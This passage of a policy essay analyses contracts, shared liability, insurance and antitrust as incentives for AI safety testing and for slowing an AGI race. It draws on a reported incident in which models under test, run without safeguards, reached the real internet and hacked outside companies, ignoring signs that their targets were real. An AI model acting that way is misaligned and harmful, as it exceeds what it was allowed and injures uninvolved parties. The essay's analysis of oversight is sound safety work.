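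| Telling the model where to look | Supplied the target's name and its addresses inside the simulation | Told the model it had no internet access, but set no limits on where it could search |
| Watching the tests | Could have reviewed the records more thoroughly | Could have done the same |
| Restraining the model | None known | Ran it without the usual safeguards, to measure its full ability |

The developers assigned blame differently. Anthropic attributed the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with its partner and said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". OpenAI (2026) also described a misconfiguration but, as CTech noted, did not place responsibility on Irregular.

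In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. After a longer investigation, it concluded that its models were also at fault, because they dismissed evidence that their targets were real and were too willing to cause harm to finish the task. A contract that assigned blame within a week of the discovery would probably have got it wrong.

Irregular attributed the choice of name to "human oversight". Security experts quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* faulted its account for omitting dates, the total number of incidents and the names of the people responsible for the fixes.

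The contracts between Irregular and the developers do not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether they included safety bonuses, penalties or limits on liability. They may have left some terms unclear, since Irregular now plans to document each test's set-up and assumptions with its customers, and OpenAI is reviewing how it agrees with testers on scope, isolation, monitoring, conditions for stopping a test and notification of incidents. This is only weak evidence that the old contracts were inadequate, because companies may also tighten adequate contracts after an embarrassment.

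Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026) reports that Irregular's technical chief, Omer Nevo, said the company had lost no clients and that its relationships with them had grown stronger. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but if he is right, the threat of losing future work, which seemed to matter so much in construction, was weak here.

### A payer that also has to work

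Either Irregular or Anthropic could have prevented the incidents by successfully checking the internet connection. They were therefore similar to Cheng's redundant reviewers, each of whom sometimes skips the review because the other may do it. A thorough check by any one of Irregular's customers could also have exposed the fault for all of them, so each developer had some reason to leave the check to someone else.

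The developer also both pays for safety work and has to do some of it. Suppose the probabilities of passing an outside assessment are the same as in the audit example: 0.9 if the developer and the contractor both do their safety work, 0.6 if only one does, and 0.4 if neither does. The work costs each of them 1, so the contractor needs a bonus of 3.33. A pass is worth 5 to the developer before it pays the bonus.

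The developer's own work adds 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 to the expected value of the test, which is more than it costs. But the developer pays the bonus only after a pass, so a pass leaves it 1.67 better off, and its work is worth only 0.3 × 1.67 = 0.5 to it. Because this is less than the work costs, the developer skips it. A contractor that expects this will skip its work too, because its effort raises the chance of passing by only 0.2 when the developer is idle, so the bonus meant to motivate the contractor leads both to skip the work.

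The developer can fix this by handing over the 3.33 in advance and letting an outsider keep it if the test fails. The developer then saves nothing from a failure, so its own work is again worth 1.5 to it.

A developer can also shirk in ways that look like ordinary management, such as setting short deadlines. Irregular says that its evaluations usually involve at least thousands of simulations and are turned around in 48 to 72 hours. If developers set those deadlines, they make careful checking harder for the contractor. A contract that penalises only the contractor would not account for the developer's role.

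### When the contractor can't pay for the damage

Irregular raised $80 million in 2025 at a valuation of $450 million, and one estimate put its staff at about 35, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*, though Nevo's figure was 50. Those sums are large for a young company but very small compared with the damage a powerful model might do. The valuation also isn't cash, and much of it would probably disappear after a disaster.

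Suppose safety work costs 1 and lowers the chance of an accident from 40% to 10%. An accident does 20 of damage to outsiders, so the work prevents 6 of damage on average. A developer that ran the test itself and had to pay for the damage would do the work. If the developer instead outsources the test, and the risk with it, to a contractor with assets of 2, the contractor can't lose more than 2. The work then saves the contractor only 0.6 on average, which is less than it costs, so the contractor skips it.

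The developer could still pay for care. If it accepts carelessness, it can hire the contractor for 0.8, which covers the contractor's 40% chance of losing 2. To get the contractor to take care, it can instead pay a bonus of 1.33 after a test without an accident, at an average cost of 1.2. Care costs the developer only 0.4 more, but a developer with no liability has no financial reason to spend it. If the law makes the developer pay the 18 that the contractor can't, care reduces its average liability by 5.4.

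In many legal systems, a company that hires an independent contractor is usually not liable for the contractor's negligence. Economists have found that the case for extending liability to the developer, which seems strong in the example, depends on who sets the contractor's reward.

Pitchford (1995), in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, showed that making a lender liable for its borrower's accidents can cause more accidents. Suppose a contractor keeps 3.5 from a job without an accident and loses everything after one. With the same chances as before, safety work is worth 1.05 to the contractor, so it does the work. Now suppose a law makes its lender pay 3 after an accident. The lender can recover this only from jobs without accidents, because the contractor has nothing left after one. Even if the lender expected careful work, it would have to charge an extra 0.33, which would lower the value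 of safety work to 0.95. The contractor would then stop doing safety work. The lender expects this, so it charges an extra 2 instead, and the chance of an accident rises to 40%.

*The Benefits of Extended Liability* (Hiriart and Martimort, 2006) is more favourable to extending liability when it falls on a principal that can design the contractor's incentives. An AI developer usually fits this description better than Pitchford's lender, since it pays the contractor and can pay more for a safe test. But the developer would recreate Pitchford's problem if it covered its own expected liability by cutting what it pays for tests that go well. A testing firm with rare skills might also have enough bargaining power to refuse a contract that puts much of its pay at risk.

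Accidents are also much rarer in practice than in these examples. Irregular says that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. A liable developer would therefore do better to pay for good inspection results than for the absence of accidents.

### How two US agencies cut contractors' fees

The US Department of Energy hires companies to run its nuclear sites and laboratories. Its standard "conditional payment of fee" clause lets it take back part of a contractor's fee after a safety failure.

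1. The contractor agrees a safety management system with the department.
2. After a failure, the department's contracting officer decides how serious it was.
3. The clause gives a range of reductions for each degree of seriousness.
4. The officer considers mitigating factors, such as how much control the contractor had, what precautions it took and whether it found the problem itself. These can bring the reduction below the range.
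5. The department reduces the fee without needing the contractor's consent.

| Degree of failure | Examples | Reduction in fee for the period |
|---|---|---|
| First | The most serious class of accident, or two second-degree failures in one period | 26% to 100% |
| Second | A less serious accident, a near miss caused by breaking the agreed safety rules, or failure to report an imminent danger | 11% to 25% |
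| Third | Failure to correct known problems, or repeated similar violations | Up to 10% |

In February 2014, a drum of radioactive waste ruptured at an underground repository in New Mexico. Workers at the Los Alamos laboratory had packed it with an unsuitable absorbent. The US Department of Energy paid the company that ran Los Alamos about $6 million of a possible $63 million in fees for that year. It also cut the fee of the separate company that ran the repository. The department penalised two contractors for one accident, much as a team-based contract would, but judged each separately.

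The case also shows that such a clause has limits, since the repository's recovery cost hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than the department could deduct from either fee.

NASA's standard clause on a "major breach of safety or security" has clearer triggers but no scale of reductions. In its long-standing form, a major safety breach is an act or omission by the contractor that leads to a death, a mission failure, at least $1 million in damage or certain serious findings by workplace safety regulators. Major security breaches include sabotage, the compromise of computer services and thefts of more than $250,000. The contractor must report the breach and, if NASA asks, investigate it. NASA can respond with any of its usual contractual remedies, including ending the contract.

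After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, NASA reportedly cut the fee of its main shuttle contractor, United Space Alliance, by about $45 million. The contract had its own fee rules, so NASA may not have used the standard clause.

An AI developer could copy the Energy Department's graded reductions, which would let it respond to a missed check without threatening to bankrupt a contractor. The credit for self-reporting is also worth copying. But both clauses let the customer judge the contractor, and neither penalizes the customer for its own omissions. Unlike the department's officials, a developer would keep the money it withheld, so someone else needs to decide on the reductions.

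### Safety work along the supply chain

Developers also sell their models to companies that build products with them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider and several competing firms that use its AI, such as travel agencies with a customer service chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency bears the cost. The provider bears none directly, but it can charge higher fees for a safer model.

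The provider first chooses how much to invest in safety training. It then bargains with each firm over the fee, after which the firms add safety training of their own and compete for customers. A firm's safety level is

k + n^ρ,

where k is the firm's own training data and n is the provider's, including a baseline for what the model could already do. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because general training is less useful for a particular firm's work. Accident costs fall as the safety level rises, but each improvement saves less than the one before.

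Tsoy finds that the firms treat the provider's work as a substitute for their own. If a firm wants a safety level of 10 and the provider supplies 4, the firm adds 6, but if the provider supplies 7, the firm adds only 3. More work by the provider doesn't make the product safer until the provider supplies more than the firm wanted, though it saves every firm the expense of doing the same work.

The provider tends to invest less than would maximise the industry's total profit, because it bargains over fees after it has spent the money, and the firms keep part of the benefit. By Tsoy's formulas, the provider's safety training is a quarter of the level that would be best for the industry if the provider and the firms have equal bargaining power, ρ is 0.5, and the firms pay a flat subscription and still do some safety work themselves. With four firms selling moderately similar products and paying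 by usage, it is about a fifth.

The firms generally do more for safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because a safer firm has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. If accident costs halve each time the safety level doubles, the formulas imply that the same four firms choose a level about 41% above the most profitable one for the industry. That level isn't necessarily too high for the public, because Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers.

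In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum on safety work for either the provider or the firms never lowers the total amount of that work, but a very strict minimum can drive the provider out of the market or lead firms not to use its AI model. Tsoy reports similar results when the provider is made liable. By contrast, an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, with one provider and one firm, found that weak regulation could reduce safety.

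The model covers common errors such as toxic replies and bad advice, but excludes catastrophes. The firms are identical and know how much the provider has invested before they act, so the provider's effort isn't hidden. Tsoy notes that the firms would collectively be willing to pay the provider for more safety work, but that bargaining over fees doesn't achieve this. A safety bonus could help if customers promise it before the provider trains the AI model and someone can check that the provider did the work.

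### A sample term sheet

Suppose a developer hires a testing firm and a cloud provider to test a new model before release. Each contractor receives a basic fee of $400,000. Each of the three companies has to do $100,000 of safety work that the others can't easily see. An independent assessor judges the whole test by examining the records and running an unannounced drill, such as opening a connection in an empty test network and seeing how soon anyone notices. The test passes with probability 0.9 if all three companies do the work and 0.6 if one skips it.

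**Shared bonus pool.** By the same calculation as in the audit example, each company needs to gain at least $333,000 from a pass, so the developer deposits $350,000 for each contractor before the test begins. The contractors receive the money if the test passes.

**Penalty on the developer.** The developer deposits another $350,000 of its own and gets it back only after a pass. If the test fails, the whole $1.05 million goes to a fund that compensates injured outsiders and pays for further testing by other firms. The fund has no say in the result, so it can't profit by causing an undeserved failure.

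If the developer kept the bonuses after a failure, it would do its own work only if a pass was worth more than about $1.03 million to it. With the deposits, it has enough reason to work even if a pass has no other value to it. The arrangement costs the developer an average of $735,000 on top of the basic fees.

**Individual floor duties.** Each company has some duties that an inspector can check directly.

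| Company | Duties |
|---|---|
| Developer | Lists in writing which systems the model may touch, checks the network's isolation itself, and allows enough time for the other checks |
| Testing firm | Checks that fictional names don't match real ones before every test, watches the tests as they run, and can stop one without losing pay |
| Cloud provider | Blocks outside connections unless both other companies approve them, and keeps a record of every change |

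A company that neglects a duty pays a penalty based on the Energy Department's scale, even if the test passes. The developer's penalties are also percentages of $400,000. All penalties go to the fund, so nobody gains by blaming a partner. The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar incident in its own tests. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes changes that could serve as duties, including real-time monitoring and tighter controls on internet access.

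These duties also give each company more reason to expect the others to work. Without that expectation, all three might skip the work that nobody can see.

**Inspection rights.** The assessor inspects one test in four at random. If a check costs $10,000, the penalty for skipping it has to be at least $40,000, or 10% of the basic fee, assuming the assessor notices every skipped check in the tests it inspects. The developer can also ask about old tests. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that a contractor that discovers a fault should be able to tell each customer whether its tests were affected. Anthropic's first search missed its January incident, so the testing firm should record the exact set-up of every test and keep those records for several years.

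**Protected reporting.** Any contact with a system outside the written list counts as an incident, even if it does no harm. A company that discovers an incident must tell the others and the assessor within 24 hours. This trigger is deliberately simpler than the one in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, which defines an incident partly by whether the AI system took "significant uninstructed actions". Under that definition, lawyers could argue for months about whether a model that was told to attack one company but attacked another was acting on instructions.

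The guidance also recommends coordinating with the affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The contract should require the coordination and notification, and set a date for the public disclosure. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google did not disclose its incidents until September, and said it didn't need to because its safety checks had worked as intended.

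A near miss that a company reports and fixes doesn't count against the bonus. After an actual incident, the contractors lose the bonus, but a contractor that reports it promptly keeps its basic fee. One that hides the incident loses both if the assessor finds out. Hiding it is unprofitable only if the assessor would discover it at least 47% of the time, since the contractor is risking its $400,000 fee to keep a $350,000 bonus. The companies should therefore send copies of their records to the assessor as the test runs, so that nobody can change them later without being noticed.

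The developer could instead let a contractor that reports an incident keep part of its bonus. But that would narrow the gap in pay between a good result and a bad one, so the developer would have to offer a larger full bonus to motivate the same work. Better record-keeping would probably cost the developer less.

The developer pays outsiders for any damage that the fund doesn't cover. It can recover some of the money from a contractor that broke a floor duty, up to a limit the contractor can afford, but it can't lower the fees for successful tests to make up the rest. If a large cloud provider refuses to change its standard terms for one customer, the developer should take over the provider's duties and do its own check of the connection.

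## Sharing safety rewards and penalties among rival developers

Rivals such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have no common employer, so the principal in a group contract among them has to be either an outsider, such as a government or an insurer, or a fund they set up themselves. They also have less reason to help each other than a developer and its contractors do, since one company's failed release may bring new customers to its rivals. And they see little of each other's work, because they keep their unreleased models secret.

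### The prize for coming first

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a working paper by economists at the University of Chicago and Vanderbilt, models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows the firm down. In the model, when more firms compete for the same resources, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

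When enough firms compete, they all race even though each expects to lose from reaching AGI. As UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains, a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Suppose a firm thinks there is a 20% chance that its rivals will cause a catastrophe that costs it 100. It expects to lose 20 even if it stays out. If racing costs 5 and gives it a one-in-three chance of a prize of 30, the firm gains by racing unless its own entry adds at least five percentage points to the risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which is mainly about states, likewise finds that a catastrophe that hits every racer equally does not affect the decision to race. A group penalty that a firm expects to suffer whatever it does would not affect that decision either.

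Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts illustrative numbers on the prize. Three labs each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Arriving a month earlier improves a lab's chance of winning the prize, which is worth

κ × π × (N − 1)/N

as a fraction of everything the lab expects to gain if there is no catastrophe. Here κ measures how much a head start helps, π is the prize's share of the industry's value and N is the number of labs. With Gan's values of 0.075, 0.5 and 3, the month is worth 2.5%. A lab that expected to gain $500 billion would therefore need about $12.5 billion for each month of delay to make up for its worse chance of winning. Few safety bonuses could compete with that.

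The table shows what happens in the model between the arrival of AI that automates machine learning engineering and the arrival of AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

| Case | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four labs racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs racing, with a head start half as useful | 29 months | 49% |
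| Two labs racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs, with no prize for speed | 55 months | 12% |
| A common limit on every lab | 69 months | 6% |

Gan takes the assumed 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also chose κ to make three labs race at the assumed speed, so the model can't show that the real prize is this powerful. If the assumed chance of catastrophe is 25% instead, a common limit lowers it to 4%, and the prize explains less of the difference.

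The direction of the results matters more for contract design. If every lab raises the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%, because the labs also race faster. A safety bonus that leaves the labs free to choose their speed could lose some of its effect in the same way. If one lab slows down to the common limit, the other two slow down somewhat, and the industry gets 27% of the benefit it would get if all three slowed down. In the University of Chicago model, the outlook is better if a lab can commit to caution, since its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's model, they may speed up instead if the prize is small enough and the change is slight.

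Rivals may sometimes hold back without a contract. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster can happen only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, and it ends both firms' profits. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, they can pace themselves, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. At levels in between, they may do either. Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Letting outsiders see unreleased models may therefore slow a race more than a bonus of any realistic size.

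The firms in this model care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if firms also considered everyone else's losses, which liability is supposed to make them do.

### Making rivals pay for each other's accidents

No AI company could pay for the worst accidents. By one estimate, the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and an AI system might help someone release a worse virus. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that when a leading developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the damage, the other leading developers should together pay the rest. Friedman bases the proposal on the state funds that protect policyholders when an American insurer fails.

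Under the simplest trigger, the rivals pay only after the responsible firm has exhausted its assets. Friedman also considers setting the trigger at a fixed sum or a percentage of the firm's capacity to pay, or leaving it to a public authority, because bankrupting a firm close to a safety breakthrough might be unwise. But a firm that expected to be spared for that reason would have less to fear from an accident.

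Each rival's share of the excess depends on how risky that rival is. A formula could estimate this risk from the firm's computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. The US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation likewise uses a formula to set what each insured bank pays. Every firm might have to pay for its rivals' accidents, so each would have a reason to monitor the others, share safety tools and press for common standards.

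Suppose five equal firms have assets of 100 each, and an accident does damage of 300. The responsible firm pays 100 and each of the other four pays 50. Safety work costs a firm 2 a year and lowers its yearly chance of an accident from 4% to 3%, which prevents damage of 3 a year on average. But the firm itself saves only 1% of 100, or 1, which is less than the 2 it would spend, so it skips the work.

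Shared liability doesn't change that calculation. The firm loses its 100 after an accident with or without the scheme, so the new liability affects only its rivals. Each of them gains 0.5 a year if the firm does the work.

| Number of firms | What each rival pays after an accident | What each rival gains from the firm's safety work | What all the rivals gain together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 1.0 | 2 |
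| 5 | 50 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 11 | 20 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 21 | 10 | 0.1 | 2 |

Now suppose it costs 0.8 a year to check whether a firm does its safety work. With three firms, a single rival might pay for the check, although each would prefer that the other did. With five, no rival would pay for it alone, so the firms free-ride on monitoring too. All five could gain by agreeing to do the safety work and pay for an inspector. Each would spend 2.8 and save 3, with 1 from its own lower risk and 2 from lower risk at the other four.

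A lower trigger weakens the firm's own incentive. If the rivals paid for everything above 60 instead of 100, the safety work would save the firm only 0.6. Friedman suggests treating the rivals' payments as loans that the responsible firm must repay, which would restore some of the incentive if the firm survived.

The riskiness formula could give firms a stronger incentive if each firm's share were proportional to its true chance of causing an accident. The first firm to do the safety work would then pay 40 instead of 50 after a rival's accident. With four rivals and a 4% chance of an accident at each, this would save it 1.6 a year on average. Together with the 1 it saves from its own lower risk, that would cover the cost of the work. But computing power, model size and revenue measure a firm's size, which two weeks of careful testing doesn't change. A formula based on them would encourage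 firms to stay smaller, which might be useful, but it wouldn't reward the safety work unless it also included inspection results.

The scheme also needs courts that hold developers liable, as Friedman acknowledges. A large enough loss would exhaust the rivals' money too. Even five firms worth $1 trillion each could cover less than a third of a $16 trillion loss, and they would probably be worth much less after such a loss.

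### How American nuclear operators share losses

Nuclear reactor owners in the United States already share the cost of one another's accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, first passed in 1957, the owner of a large reactor buys $500 million of private insurance for the site. If an accident costs more, every owner must contribute up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, plus a 5% surcharge, in instalments of no more than about $25 million a year. With around 95 reactors, the insurance and contributions together provide roughly $16 billion. The owners owe nothing beyond that, and Congress must decide how to compensate the victims.

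No accident has required payments from the second layer. Private insurers paid about $71 million after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, all from the first layer.

Well-run and badly run reactors owe the same contribution, so the scheme doesn't reward owners for taking care. It also gives a single owner little reason to inspect someone else's plant. Suppose an accident costs $10 billion more than the site's own insurance covers, or about $105 million for each reactor in the industry. If an owner with one reactor cut the yearly chance of such an accident at another plant by a tenth of a percentage point, that owner would save about $105,000 a year on average, while the whole industry would save $10 million.

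After Three Mile Island, the owners solved this problem by setting up a joint inspector, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It regularly sends teams that include engineers from other companies to every plant, and grades what they find. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. The government had shut down Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant after finding operators asleep. In 1988, INPO sharply criticised the company's management, and its top executives soon left.

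Shared liability was probably not the main reason for setting up INPO, because an owner's maximum contribution at the time was only $5 million per reactor. The owners had more reason to fear that another accident anywhere would turn the public and the government against all of them. AI developers may have a similar fear even without a law that makes them share liability.

The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the 2000s, but it is hard to tell how much INPO contributed to this improvement. Over the same period, government regulation became stricter, equipment improved and operators gained experience, and there was no comparable group of reactors without INPO. Peer inspection has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor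 vessel. Neither INPO nor government inspectors had caught it.

AI developers would find it harder to copy INPO. Most reactor owners in 1979 were local monopolies that could show each other their plants without losing customers, and the plants changed slowly. An engineer from a rival AI developer might learn something worth billions during an inspection, so an AI version would probably need independent inspectors. INPO also had the support of a regulator that could close a plant, and an AI version would probably need some way to stop a developer that ignored its inspectors.

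### When insurance makes developers safer

An insurer can also act as the principal, by charging less to a developer that does its safety work. In the example with five firms, full cover for an accident would cost a careless firm 4% of 300, or 12 a year, before the insurer's own expenses. If the insurer can see that the firm does the safety work, it can lower the premium to 9. The firm then spends 2 to save 3, so it does the work without any help from its rivals. But if the insurer can't tell, the premium is the same either way, and the firm loses even the small incentive it had before it was insured, because the insurer now pays the 100 that the firm used to risk.

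A self-interested firm wouldn't buy this policy unless the law required it. Without insurance, it expects to lose only 4% of its own 100, or 4 a year, so it has no reason to pay 12 to protect other people.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when an insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that coverage encourages. Insurers have the most potential to help where firms are already too careless, for example because their assets are too small to pay for the damage, they are racing for customers or their founders are overconfident. Trout finds all of these conditions in the AI industry. How much insurers achieve depends on the type of risk, customer and insurer, and on how much insurers compete. An insurer that wants more customers, for instance, may charge too little and ask few questions.

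The paper therefore recommends a narrow legal requirement.

- It should cover catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, because the market already gives firms some reason to avoid small accidents that hurt their own customers.
- It should encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own.
- It should bar developers from meeting the requirement with an insurance company of their own that covers nobody else.
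- Clear rules should put liability on one party whether or not it was at fault.

A mutual insurer would resemble shared residual liability, since its members would pay for each other's accidents through their premiums, but it would also inspect them. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance and so has an interest in the conclusion, although the company didn't fund the research.

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, quoted by the Institute for Law & AI, are more doubtful. They think liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in ways that encourage safety. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comment that insurance probably won't work without liability. If nobody can make a developer pay, an insurer has little to cover. Insurers are also pulling back from AI, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens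 to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests catastrophe bonds for losses too big for ordinary insurers. Investors in these bonds earn interest but lose their money if the catastrophe happens, so they could demand higher interest from a careless developer. Like insurers, though, they would have trouble finding out which developers are careless.

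### Rewards instead of penalties

Rival developers could also pay into a fund that rewards safety work. Since each builds its own system, an inspector can usually judge them separately, which weakens the case for a group reward.

Suppose each of the five firms puts down a deposit and gets it back if it passes an inspection. A firm passes 90% of the time if it does the safety work and 60% of the time if it doesn't. The work costs the firm 2 and saves it 1 even without the deposit, so the deposit has to add an incentive worth the other 1.

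| Rule for returning the deposit | Deposit needed | Average loss for a firm that does the work |
|---|---|---|
| The firm passes its own inspection | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| All five firms pass | 5.1 | 2.1 |

The group rule costs a careful firm about six times as much, because the firm loses its deposit whenever any of the five fails. A group rule makes more sense for things the firms can only do together. For example, a fund could pay all five a bonus if they all closed a newly reported security hole within a week. The firm that discovered the hole would then have a reason to warn the others quickly and help the slowest.

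*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Members can share safety information, though few details of that arrangement are public. The Forum's pooled AI Safety Fund supports independent research. This research can benefit everyone, but paying for it doesn't reward a developer for testing its own model carefully.

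A government could subsidise developers. Using a theoretical model with no data, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving firms more resources always speeds up the race. When there are few firms, the extra resources can still make the result safer, because firms spend part of them on safety. When there are many, the extra resources make the result less safe. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore see some merit in limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, or in a cautious public project that encourages private firms to slow down. However, limiting the number of AI companies would give those left a great deal of market power. Paying for specified safety work, such as outside testing, seems less risky than giving developers money they can spend on speed.

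Developers could also reward each other with models. *Paid with Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies groups that train a model together and give each member a version whose accuracy depends on its contribution. The main problem is hidden information, because each member knows its own costs but the group doesn't. The paper's abstract doesn't mention safety effort.

Rival developers could build a shared filter that detects attempts to misuse a model, and reward the companies that supplied the most examples of attacks with the best version instead of money. But the company with the worst filter would be the easiest to attack, and an accident there could hurt everyone. Rewarding contributors with more capable general models would be worse, because it would speed up the race. A reasonable compromise might be to give the top contributors each new filter a few weeks before everyone else.

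### What competition law allows

The Sherman Act bars American companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, but weigh the benefits of most others against the harm to competition. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, thinks that most joint safety work would survive a legal challenge, but that fear of a challenge can still deter companies from trying it. A joint pause is a harder case, because a court could see it as an agreement to restrict output.

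An agreement that pays rivals for passing inspections or reporting incidents is therefore probably much safer legally than one that pays them to delay a release. That is a drawback, because speed is what most needs restraining in Gan's model. Rivals would also have to keep their costs, customers and plans from one another, so an independent administrator should collect the figures that determine payments. Liability imposed by statute is less of a problem, since the firms haven't agreed to it among themselves. They might still make agreements in response, and Friedman suggests exempting those agreements in the same law.

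Felstead describes four possible remedies.

| Remedy | What it would allow | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Temporary limits on output that respond to a specific danger | Congress has to pass it |
| Copy the exemption for sharing information about cyber threats | Sharing safety research and warnings | It probably wouldn't cover a pause |
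| Issue new guidelines to replace those the agencies withdrew in 2024 | More confidence about ordinary joint research | Guidelines don't stop private lawsuits |
| Ask the Justice Department to review a proposal in advance | An official view of one specific agreement | Companies have to ask each time |

The first remedy would fill a gap in existing law. The Act protects some joint research from automatic condemnation and triple damages, but it excludes agreements that restrict output.

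In *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, Koenig (2026) reported in October that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* found current and former officials sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who suspects that an exemption would protect the companies from competition, made the "moat-digging" remark. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division invited the developers to discuss specific concerns, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance. Miller, a lawyer, also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

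A court may soon test whether antitrust law allows rival AI developers to coordinate on safety. *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust…* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a newsletter post written by ChatGPT, describes a suit filed in September against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged pact to slow development. The post says that the public evidence falls short of proving an unlawful cartel. The question was still open in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether such cooperation needs special protection.

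### What the companies have promised to pay

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Felstead notes that they focused on models already available to the public, perhaps because they feared that sharing unreleased ones would attract regulators. He mentions no payment that depended on the results. Testing a released model can still uncover faults, but too late to influence the decision to release it.

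The promises of September 2026 go further, though mostly without money at stake. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and to let outside evaluators work inside each company. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX joined the call the same day. OpenAI promised to match the commitment on evaluators, but no public agreement appears to specify what it would pay for them or what it would forfeit if it didn't bring them in. The White House accord that six companies signed at the end of the month covers internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. Gan points out that the accord is voluntary and has no penalties.

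Anthropic has given the most financial detail. According to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up embedded evaluation. The evaluators will have about as much access as an employee and can report incidents. But an expectation to invest is weaker than an obligation, and the announcement mentions no penalty if either company spends less.

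The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now but wants government or pooled funding in the long run. Anthropic is also discussing similar pilots with non-profit groups, including the evaluator METR, that would use their own money. An evaluator paid by the developer it evaluates has a reason to be lenient, much like an inspector whom a party can influence. A pool would help if every developer paid a fixed contribution in advance and had no say in who evaluated it. Each developer could also put down a deposit that it would lose if the evaluators reported being shut out of a training run. The deposit would be an individual contract, but it would give rivals some of the information they need to sensibly agree to pay for each other's accidents.
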